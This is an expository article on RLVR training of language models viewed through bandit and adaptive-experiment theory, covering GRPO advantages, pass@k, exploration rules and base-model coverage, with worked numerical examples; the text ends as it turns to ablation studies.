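# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards viewed as adaptive experimentation

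## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in what sense is it an experiment?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the right ones more likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution for the model to copy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes repeating this process with the same questions, in some cases hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert was part of the group that coined the name, and credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this training successfully.

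Each pass through the training loop resembles a round of an experiment. The model tries an answer, a verifier scores it, and the score changes what the model tries next. Statisticians call such an experiment adaptive, and since the 1930s they have studied how to allocate a limited number of trials. How much of their theory applies to RLVR depends on what happens inside a training step.

### One training step

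A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. For any given problem, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, and in this sense it is a policy. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. A rollout is one complete response that the policy generates for one problem. The verifier is the program that checks the rollout and returns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

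Verifiers can be very simple. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box, a pattern search extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if the number is 77. For a programming problem, the verifier can run the code against tests and give a reward of 1 only if every test passes. The reasoning that led to the answer does not affect the reward.

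Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It generates several responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the benchmark. In the original version a learned reward model did the scoring. With a verifier in its place, one step runs like this:

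1. The policy generates a group of G rollouts for each problem in the batch.
2. The verifier scores every rollout.
3. The algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so as to raise the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lower the probability of rollouts with negative ones.

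Suppose G = 8 and two of the eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and each correct rollout pulls three times as hard as each wrong one pushes. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by G − 1 instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

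More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the group is correct, the correct rollouts get an advantage of $+\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ and the wrong ones get $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while seven successes among eight get only +0.38 each. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns only from active groups, which contain both correct and wrong rollouts. To avoid dividing zero by zero, implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator.

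The update in step 4 maximizes an objective that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) writes as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout i under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratio starts at 1. Clipping keeps any single update from going too far. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops improving once the probability of a correct rollout has risen by 20%, or that of a wrong one has fallen by 20%. Many implementations apply the same formula token by token and give every token the rollout's advantage, so a correct response also reinforces any pointless detour it contains.

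The last term penalizes drift from a reference policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reference often starts as the base model, but it can change during training. In the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty is also optional. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows β to be zero, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the term, and *AgentMath* omits it to encourage exploration.

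Each step of that run used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Success rates and pass@k

A problem's success rate p is the probability that one rollout from the current policy solves it. The average of p over a set of problems is pass@1, the kind of figure in the AIME result above. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct, which for a single problem equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

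Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when it had 100 samples per problem and only one had to be correct. Three of the problems, on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, show how this gap arises.

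| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

More attempts raise the easy problem only from 0.90 to 1.00 but help the other two far more. The formula must be applied to each problem before averaging. Applying it to the average success rate of 0.36 would give a pass@10 of 0.99 rather than 0.63, because that treats three very different problems as identical.

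Pass@k with a large k is a rough measure of coverage, meaning how much probability a policy gives to correct solutions, including rare ones. If one policy solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. But the first has a pass@10 of 0.999, while the second still has 0.5. Much of the argument over whether RLVR gives a model new abilities is based on comparing trained models with their base models in this way.

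In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate it. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the share of all possible k-sample draws that contain no correct sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of 50 correct samples out of 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the estimator puts pass@10 at about 0.95. The method assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, that the samples are independent draws from the same model on the same prompt. The sampling settings also affect the result. For one mid-sized Codex model, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) that maximized pass@1 was 0.2, while pass@100 was highest at 0.8. A low pass@100 can therefore mean that the model rarely finds the solution, or just that the sampling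 was too narrow to show it.

### Adaptive experiments and bandits

The theory of adaptive experiments began with Thompson (1933), *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, which considered two rival treatments with unknown success rates. An experimenter could use both equally up to some point and then drop one entirely. Thompson instead proposed a gradual shift, using each treatment in proportion to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one.

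Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, tested this with a cardboard lid and ball bearings, some dulled with copper sulphate so that the two kinds could stand for the two treatments. Before each trial, Thompson shuffled the balls and lined them up, and their order determined the next treatment with the required probability. After the trial, Thompson added another ball of the matching kind to the box. In four simulated runs of 40 trials each, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The device used the worse treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times, compared with 20 times under an even split.

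Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, stated the problem in a form that others took up, and the National Academy of Sciences (2024) counts it among the research areas Robbins created. A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, chooses which coin to use for each toss, and earns a dollar for each head. A simple rule is to stay with a coin after heads and switch after tails. If coin A lands heads half the time and coin B 90% of the time, a player following this rule earns about 83 cents per toss in the long run, compared with 90 for someone who knows that B is better and 70 for someone who just alternates. Robbins also described a rule that achieves the full 90 cents in the long run. The player tosses each coin on a sparse schedule fixed in advance, and on all remaining tosses uses the coin with the better average so far. The scheduled tosses become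 rarer but never stop, so an unlucky start cannot make the player abandon the better coin permanently.

The modern name for this is the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each arm is an option with an unknown average reward, and the player sees only the reward of the arm they chose. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, say this limited feedback is what makes bandits a natural model of experiments, since giving a patient one treatment doesn't show how the other would have worked. Exploration means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation means using the arm that already looks best.

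Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm used in trial t, the cumulative regret over T trials is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$. Thirty tosses of coin A in a session of 100 give a cumulative regret of 30 × 0.4 = 12 dollars. Simple regret measures only the loss from the final choice, so it is 0.4 dollars for a player who settles on A and zero for one who settles on B.

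In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information (the context) before each choice, and the best arm can depend on it. In a medical trial, the context might be a blood marker that predicts which patients respond to which drug.

### What an experiment can be for

The best way to divide the trials depends on whether the experimenter wants good results during the experiment, a good choice at the end, or accurate estimates of how the options differ. The two coins show how much these aims conflict.

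Suppose the results so far make it 90% likely that B is the better coin. A player who wants to win money during the session can follow Thompson's rule and give B 90% of the next tosses. A player who only cares about picking the better coin at the end needs a different rule. *Adaptive Experiments for Policy Choice* (Esposito and Sautmann, 2022) uses exploration sampling, which gives each arm a share of trials proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the arm is best. With two coins, each always gets half the tosses. With three arms at probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the shares are 49%, 40% and 11%. Thompson's rule would give the runner-up only 8%, but exploration sampling gives it more because those trials could still change the final choice.

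Accurately estimating the difference between two averages requires yet another split. Robbins noted that the estimate is most precise when the numbers of observations are proportional to the standard deviations. Coins A and B have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3, so A, the worse coin, should get five tosses for every three of B.

Esposito and Sautmann ran an experiment of the second kind in Kenya, testing six formats of automated phone call meant to get parents reading with their children. After one wave of calls, the algorithm assigned between 0% and 39% of the second wave to each format. Parents started the exercises on 8.40% of calls in the winning format, against 3.93% in the worst, and the winner had an estimated 93% probability of being the best. In simulations based on the same data, a design with equal groups reached a probability of 86% on average. The gain is modest, though it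 came from a single round of adaptation. Adapting also leaves the estimates for the abandoned formats imprecise, and the winner's estimate tends to be too high because an option often wins partly by luck.

### RLVR as a bandit problem

The terms of the two fields line up fairly well.

| Adaptive experiment | RLVR |
|---|---|
| Context | Problem |
| Arm | Response, or type of response |
| Trial | Rollout |
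| Measurement | Verifier's reward |
| Assignment rule | Policy |
| Wave of trials | Training step |

*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this mapping. It starts from a version of RLVR simplified to resemble a contextual bandit as closely as possible, with one rollout per problem, 32 problems per step, and the raw reward in place of an advantage. Across three small models and two mathematics datasets, this procedure raised pass@1 on test problems by 0.00 to 0.60. Adding GRPO's advantage calculation raised it by another 0.00 to 0.10. So where training helps at all, most of the gain seems to come from the bandit-like core. However, the model that gained 0.60 started at 0.00 on grade-school problems but at 0.19 on a harder set, which suggests that part of its gain came from learning the expected answer format.

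What counts as an arm depends on the purpose. If an arm is one exact response, its reward has no randomness, so a single trial reveals it. Xie and colleagues point out that this makes RLVR easier than an ordinary bandit in one respect, because a reward of 1 immediately identifies a best arm, whereas one head reveals little about a coin's bias. But the policy will hardly ever generate the same long response twice, so knowledge about exact responses is of little use. It is often more helpful to define an arm as a type of response, such as a particular solution method. The reward is then random, because a method succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Overman and Bayati (2026) call such types "completion modes" in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*.

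RLVR's aim is closest to making a good final choice, because training is meant to produce a good final policy and the rewards collected along the way don't matter in themselves. The relevant measure is therefore simple regret rather than cumulative regret, except that the final policy has to do well on problems it has never seen. Accurate estimates are hardly an aim during training. If the policy solves a problem with probability p = 0.25, the average reward over eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.15, and GRPO uses this rough average once and then discards it. Researchers estimate performance later, when they freeze the policy and measure pass@k.

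In theory, GRPO allocates trials poorly for this aim. It keeps shifting probability towards responses that have been earning reward, and it samples its next trials from those same probabilities. This approach suits a problem where the reward from every trial counts. An experimenter who cared only about the final choice would give more trials to the alternatives they were still unsure about.

Using earlier results to shape later trials appears to improve training. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of training a model on its own correct answers. One drew all the answers from the starting model, like an experiment with a design fixed in advance. The other used on-policy sampling, which draws answers only from the current version of the model as it trains. On two benchmarks, the methods performed about equally well early in training, but the on-policy version later did clearly better. The comparison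 used only one model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and is small by present standards.

### Where the comparison strains

Bandit theory usually assumes that choosing an arm does not alter it. This held in the Kenyan trial, where the six phone calls stayed the same whatever the algorithm decided. In RLVR, the policy chooses the trials, carries them out, and changes as a result. Suppose proof by induction works on 20% of attempts at some problem. Training may lead the model to choose induction more often, and it may also make the model better at induction, which raises that arm's success rate. Regret then can't be measured against a fixed best arm. The end product of RLVR is also different, because it is the assignment rule, whereas an ordinary trial would deliver a treatment.

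Contexts are not separate either, because all problems share one set of parameters. An update on a geometry problem also shifts the probabilities of responses to algebra problems. Developers want some of this transfer, because without it nothing learned in training would carry over to new problems. The designer of a bandit algorithm can decide how results in one context affect estimates for another, but in RLVR this depends on the internals of a neural network, and an update on one problem can help or harm performance on another.

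Many bandit algorithms also begin by trying every arm once, which is impossible here because there are too many arms. Even with a vocabulary of two words, there would be about $10^{301}$ different responses of 1,000 words, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts could run to tens of thousands of tokens with a far larger vocabulary. The base model therefore has to narrow the choices before the first trial, and a solution to which it gives almost no probability may never be sampled.

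The most important difference for what training misses is that plain GRPO never chooses a trial for the information it would bring. Thompson's rule keeps count of past trials, so it tries a treatment that failed on its only trial far more often than one that failed a hundred times. GRPO keeps no such count, and Overman and Bayati observe that its variety comes from repeated random sampling, with no mechanism that tracks uncertainty. Their bandit analysis of this kind of learning leaves out contexts and any structure shared between arms, and they offer it as an analogy to GRPO rather than a result about it.

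If the policy gives some method a probability of 0.001 on a given problem, a group of 16 rollouts will include it about 1.6% of the time. When the method doesn't appear, Robbins's rule would eventually force a trial of it. GRPO keeps no tally of trials and has no such schedule, so the method's probability in the next group depends on how the other rollouts changed the shared parameters. Judging by the coin problem alone, we would expect such an algorithm to get stuck early, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's climb from 15.6% to 77.9% needs explaining.

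## Why can training succeed without planned exploration?

An algorithm that doesn't account for the uncertainty in its estimates can easily fail on the coin problem, because an unlucky start can make it permanently abandon the better of the two arms. This kind of failure is less likely in RLVR, mainly because the base model already solves many training problems some of the time. Two algorithms that do plan their exploration show what GRPO leaves out.

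### How bandit algorithms use uncertainty

A greedy player always uses the arm with the best average so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the example of an arm whose average reward the player estimates at 0.4, with great uncertainty. It might be the best arm, but a greedy player will hardly ever find out. Adding random trials helps a little, but many go to arms the player could already have ruled out.

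Upper-confidence-bound algorithms give each arm a bonus that is larger the less the player has tried it. The standard version is UCB1, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes as adding optimism to the estimated value of each arm. In round t, the score of arm a is

$$\hat\mu_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_a$ is its number of trials, and c sets the strength of exploration. The player uses the arm with the highest score. Suppose coin A has landed heads 30 times in 50 tosses and coin B once in two. With c = 1, A scores 0.88 and B scores 1.91, so the player tosses B. Six tails in a row would send the player back to A. But because ln t keeps growing, B's bonus slowly recovers and B eventually gets another toss. With K arms and T trials, the cumulative regret of UCB1 is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$,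 so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

Thompson's rule achieves something similar through randomness. It uses each arm in proportion to the probability that the arm is best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that this is equivalent to drawing one plausible success rate for each arm and using the arm with the highest draw. For 0/1 rewards, the version in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) draws from a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, where S and F count the arm's successes and failures. For an arm with no successes, the probability that the draw exceeds 0.5 is 0.25 after one failure and about $4\times10^{-31}$ after 100.

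GRPO's update contains nothing comparable. *VSPO* (2026) works out the push that one GRPO step gives to arm i on average, if the policy uses the arm with probability π(i) and its reward is r(i):

$$\frac{(G-1)\,\pi(i)\,\big(r(i)-\mu\big)}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The formula is an approximation because it divides one average by another. It gives two arms with the same probability and reward the same update, even if the policy has sampled one twice and the other two thousand times.

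### The trap with few arms

Softmax exploration, or Boltzmann exploration, is a classic rule that ignores uncertainty in much the same way. The player chooses arm i with probability proportional to $e^{\eta_t \hat\mu_i}$. When $\eta_t$ is small, the choice is nearly random, and when it is large, the player almost always chooses the arm with the best average. Players usually raise $\eta_t$ as they learn more.

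Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, proved that raising the inverse temperature $\eta_t$ too fast can make regret grow in proportion to the number of trials. Their counterexample has two arms. Arm B always pays 0.5, while arm A pays 1 with a probability slightly above one half and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose A pays on 60% of trials, and the player tries each arm once and then sets $\eta_t = 4\ln t$. In 40% of runs, A fails its first trial, so its average is 0 and B's is 0.5. The probability of choosing A in round t is then $1/(1+t^2)$, which is 10% in round 3 and 1% in round 10. This probability shrinks so quickly that the player has a 68% chance of never trying A again. At least 27% of all runs therefore stay on the worse arm permanently, losing an average of 0.1 per trial.

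Raising $\eta_t$ more slowly causes the opposite problem. Even a player who knew both averages exactly would waste too many trials on the worse arm unless $\eta_t$ grew at least as fast as $\ln(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$, where Δ is the gap between the arms. For a gap of 0.1, this is roughly 10 ln t, which is even faster than the schedule that got stuck. The player can avoid both problems by keeping $\eta_t$ constant for a long first phase and then raising it. But the right length for that phase depends on the gap and the total number of trials, and the player usually knows neither.

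Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the failure to the rule treating every average as equally reliable, however few trials it is based on. They add random noise to each average, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, so that an arm with one bad trial keeps getting chances. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) instead adds occasional phases of pure exploration to the rule, much like Robbins's scheduled tosses.

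Unlike the rule in this proof, GRPO keeps no average for each arm. It moves the policy's parameters a little after each batch of rollouts. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that such gradient updates eventually find the best arm in an ordinary bandit problem. The softmax rule keeps amplifying an old average as $\eta_t$ rises, whereas a gradient update has less effect on arms that the policy seldom chooses. But this result doesn't explain why training makes progress in a reasonable time when there are $10^{301}$ possible responses.

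### Why many good arms help

Ignoring uncertainty does much less harm when there are many arms and a fair number of them are good. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) found that the greedy rule, which can fail badly in the standard problem, is highly competitive with many arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) had already proved a guarantee for this rule. Overman and Bayati extend the guarantee to softmax exploration with a rising $\eta_t$, with RLVR in mind.

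In their model, each of m arms has a success rate drawn independently from the same prior distribution. They require the prior to be "β-regular", meaning that the probability of a success rate above 1 − ε is within constant factors of $\varepsilon^\beta$ for small ε. The main theorem covers β = 1, which includes the uniform prior. Under a uniform prior, each arm has a 5% chance of a success rate above 0.95. With 3 arms, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.95 is $1-0.95^3$, or 14%. With 100 arms, the chance is 99%, and five arms exceed 0.95 on average.

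A greedy player who tries each of these 100 arms once will see about half of them succeed. The player then uses one of those until it fails and moves to another that has not yet failed. An arm with a success rate of 0.5 lasts two more trials on average, and an arm at 0.98 lasts fifty. Bad luck sometimes eliminates an excellent arm early, as it did in the two-arm example, but here others nearly as good remain.

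Softmax also sometimes chooses arms other than the one with the best average. Suppose the averages of 100 arms are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and that $\eta_t$ = 50. The player then chooses the leading arm only 39% of the time, because several arms are just behind it. But only 0.4% of choices go to arms more than 0.10 below the leader, because the softmax weights fall off exponentially. The average loss is 0.015 per trial. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that regret is the sum over arms of the gap to the best arm times the number of trials. Fifty trials of an arm that is worse by 0.01 therefore add the same regret as one trial of an arm that is worse by 0.5.

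With $m$ arms and $T$ trials, the theorem bounds average cumulative regret by order $m + T/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes largely from trying every arm once. The second comes from settling for arms slightly worse than the best, a gap that shrinks as $m$ grows. For 10,000 trials, the sum is 1,010 with 10 arms, 200 with 100 arms, and 1,010 with 1,000 arms. The best number of arms is about $\sqrt{T}$, which makes regret also of order $\sqrt{T}$, close to the best any algorithm can do in this setting.

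Simulations agree with the theory in both regimes. With 20 arms and 50,000 trials, average regret was 1,056 for the greedy rule, 604 for softmax and 102 for Thompson sampling. With 400 arms and 5,000 trials, softmax was slightly ahead of Thompson sampling, at 398 to 444. UCB1 did roughly ten times worse than the other algorithms, so planned exploration can do more harm than good when there are many arms. The greedy rule's regret also depends heavily on how common good arms are. With 50 arms, it rose from 43 to 389 when the prior changed from β = 0.3, where excellent arms are common, to β = 5, where they are extremely rare.

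A language model cannot try every arm once, so Overman and Bayati's most relevant simulations omit this step. The player instead starts with a prior estimate for each arm, which counts as much as evidence from four trials. An accurate estimate equals the arm's true success rate, and a noisy one has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives average regret over 50,000 trials.

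| Arms | Prior estimates | Softmax without them | Softmax with them | Thompson sampling with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Noisy | 721 | 588 | 123 |
| 2,000 | Noisy | about 2,000 | 174 | 1,166 |
| 2,000 | Accurate | about 2,000 | 77 | 908 |

With many arms, even a noisy ranking puts some good arms near the top, and a few trials are enough to correct its worst mistakes. A base model supplies such a ranking because it gives every response a probability before training begins. A bad ranking can do harm if the player never stops relying on it. Another version of softmax multiplied its choice probabilities by a factor based on the prior in every round, somewhat like GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference policy. With 20 arms and noisy estimates, this version's regret was 1,448, twice that of softmax with no prior.

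In RLVR, a base model that produces correct responses with non-negligible probability, which pass@k can measure, corresponds to a bandit problem with plentiful good arms. Overman and Bayati offer this only as an analogy and describe their result as "far from a model of what happens in GRPO". Their theorem leaves out contexts, concerns a rule that stores an average for every arm, and bounds cumulative regret, whereas the goal of RLVR is a good final policy. The analogy still suggests that a crude algorithm may be enough when good responses are common under the base model, but it gives no reason to expect this when they are rare.

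### The verifier settles a response in one trial

Most of the difficulty in bandit problems comes from noise. At the usual statistical standards, an experimenter has to toss each coin nearly 400 times to tell one that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one. By contrast, one trial is enough to determine the value of an exact response to a mathematics problem, as Hu, Xie and colleagues also stress in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026).

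A deterministic verifier always passes a correct response, which removes the danger in the two-arm example, where the better arm looked bad because it failed once. One check settles whether a response is correct, so an uncertainty bonus for that response would add nothing. The remaining problem is to find a correct response. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the first correct rollout takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 4 attempts at p = 0.25 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001.

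The value of a solution method still needs estimating, and a verifier can be consistently wrong. If an incorrect program passes an incomplete set of tests, running the same tests again won't expose the error.

### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine how much planned exploration could help with this search. They count two costs separately: the number of responses that the learner has to score, and the number that it has to generate. To measure how well the base model covers the responses of the best policy, they use the coverage coefficient

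$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here x is a problem, y is a response, and π* is the policy with the highest reward minus the penalty for drifting from the base model. If π* gives some response a probability of 0.8 and the base model gives it 0.001, the coefficient is at least 800. Informally, the coefficient is the number of samples the base model needs to produce a good response by chance.

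A learner that samples from its current policy may have to score about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ responses, up to a limit set by the drift penalty. Planned exploration can require far fewer, because an algorithm that adds a bonus for novelty can learn from a number of scored responses that doesn't depend on coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must still generate on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ responses, up to a similar limit, unless it scores a sizeable fraction of all possible responses.

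The proof uses a case where only one response among a vast number is good. The base model rarely produces it, and changing the model's parameters helps only if the new parameters already point almost exactly towards it. Even with planned exploration, the learner must either search blindly through parameter settings, which takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to both limits. It generates many responses from the base model but sends the verifier only those that differ enough from the responses already scored.

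The results hold for a simplified class of models in which, roughly, only the last layer learns. If they carry over to full-sized models, planned exploration would help a lot where scoring is slow, for instance when a program takes hours to test. In most mathematics training, checking a final answer takes almost no time and generating the rollout takes most of the compute, so GRPO's lack of planning may do less harm than the bandit literature suggests.

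Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure, because the coefficient above depends entirely on the single worst-covered response. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from a good policy π is at least N times less likely under the model $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

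A lower coverage profile is better. Suppose a good policy uses four solutions equally often, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The good policy's probabilities are then 2.5, 25, 250 and 2,500 times the model's. Two of these four ratios are at least 100, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.5. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

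Coverage comes from pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Cutting a continuation's probability to a tenth adds the same amount to the loss whether the probability was 0.5 or 0.001, so training discourages the model from neglecting rare continuations. Theoretical analysis shows that coverage can improve faster than the loss and can avoid the loss's dependence on text length. However, a lower loss does not guarantee better coverage. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. Pretraining also does not help in this way with solutions that are absent from the data.

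Coverage partly explains DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success. Its average accuracy on AIME was already 15.6% at the start of training. If its training problems were about as hard for it as AIME, groups of 16 rollouts averaged two or three correct ones from the first step.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simple language model with one correct response per problem. If the base model gives that response a probability α, the number of rollouts that training needs grows in proportion to 1/α. For a response that the base model finds no more likely than random text, this number is exponential in the response's length. A verifier that can check the response after every token can greatly reduce this number. For example, if the vocabulary has two words and the response is 20 words long, blind guessing takes about a million attempts on average, but someone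 told after each word whether it was right needs at most 40.

### Experiments that change the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by varying it in models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave a reward of 1, with a penalty for length, if the response contained an exact line based on the film *Forrest Gump*, about life being like a box of chocolates. They ran the same training from the original model, a copy first trained to produce the line more often, and a copy first trained to avoid it. They estimated each model's probability of producing the line from 10,000 samples.

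| Model | Original: before → after | Raised: before → after | Suppressed: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B, which started at about 3.5%, made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. We would expect such a plateau if early successes are rare and each makes the next one likelier. A group of 16 rollouts has a 44% chance of containing at least one success when the success rate is 3.52%, and a 7% chance when it is 0.48%. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, "failed entirely", but their figures show it reaching 10.0%, so it may have been learning slowly when training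 ended. The largest model never produced the line and learned nothing, so size did not compensate for missing coverage.

They repeated the experiment with a problem from the 2025 AIME. The task was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each figure comes from 128 samples. The original model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after (5 and 13 correct samples). The copy with a raised probability went from 26.6% to 85.9%. So two models that started between 3.5% and 4% ended at 99.9% on the film line and 10.2% on the AIME problem. Coverage matters, but the starting probability alone doesn't determine the success rate after training.

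The most striking gains came from dense rewards, which give partial credit for incomplete success. For the film line, Clay and colleagues based the reward on the number of edits needed to turn the model's output into the target. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. The copy with a raised probability did worse under this reward than under the all-or-nothing one, probably because a near miss earned almost as much reward as the exact line. For the AIME problem, another language model checked each response for five key steps of the solution, and the reward rose steeply with each step present. The original model went from 3.9% to 92.2%, passing the copy that had started at 26.6%. Its successful rollouts combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the one used to train that copy.

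Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, if the reward is dense and accurate enough. This fits the theory of checking a response token by token, but the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. They built the partial credit for the AIME problem from its known solution, which a developer would not have for an unsolved problem. The two models that benefited already succeeded 0.5% and 3.9% of the time before training. The suppressed copy, which started at 0% on the AIME problem, stayed at 0% under the dense reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned some of the intermediate steps but never combined them into a correct answer.

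### How much of the algorithm is needed

If training succeeds mainly because of coverage, a very simple algorithm should succeed wherever coverage is good. Two studies from January 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, tested this by reducing RLVR to something close to a plain bandit algorithm and then adding the usual components back one at a time.

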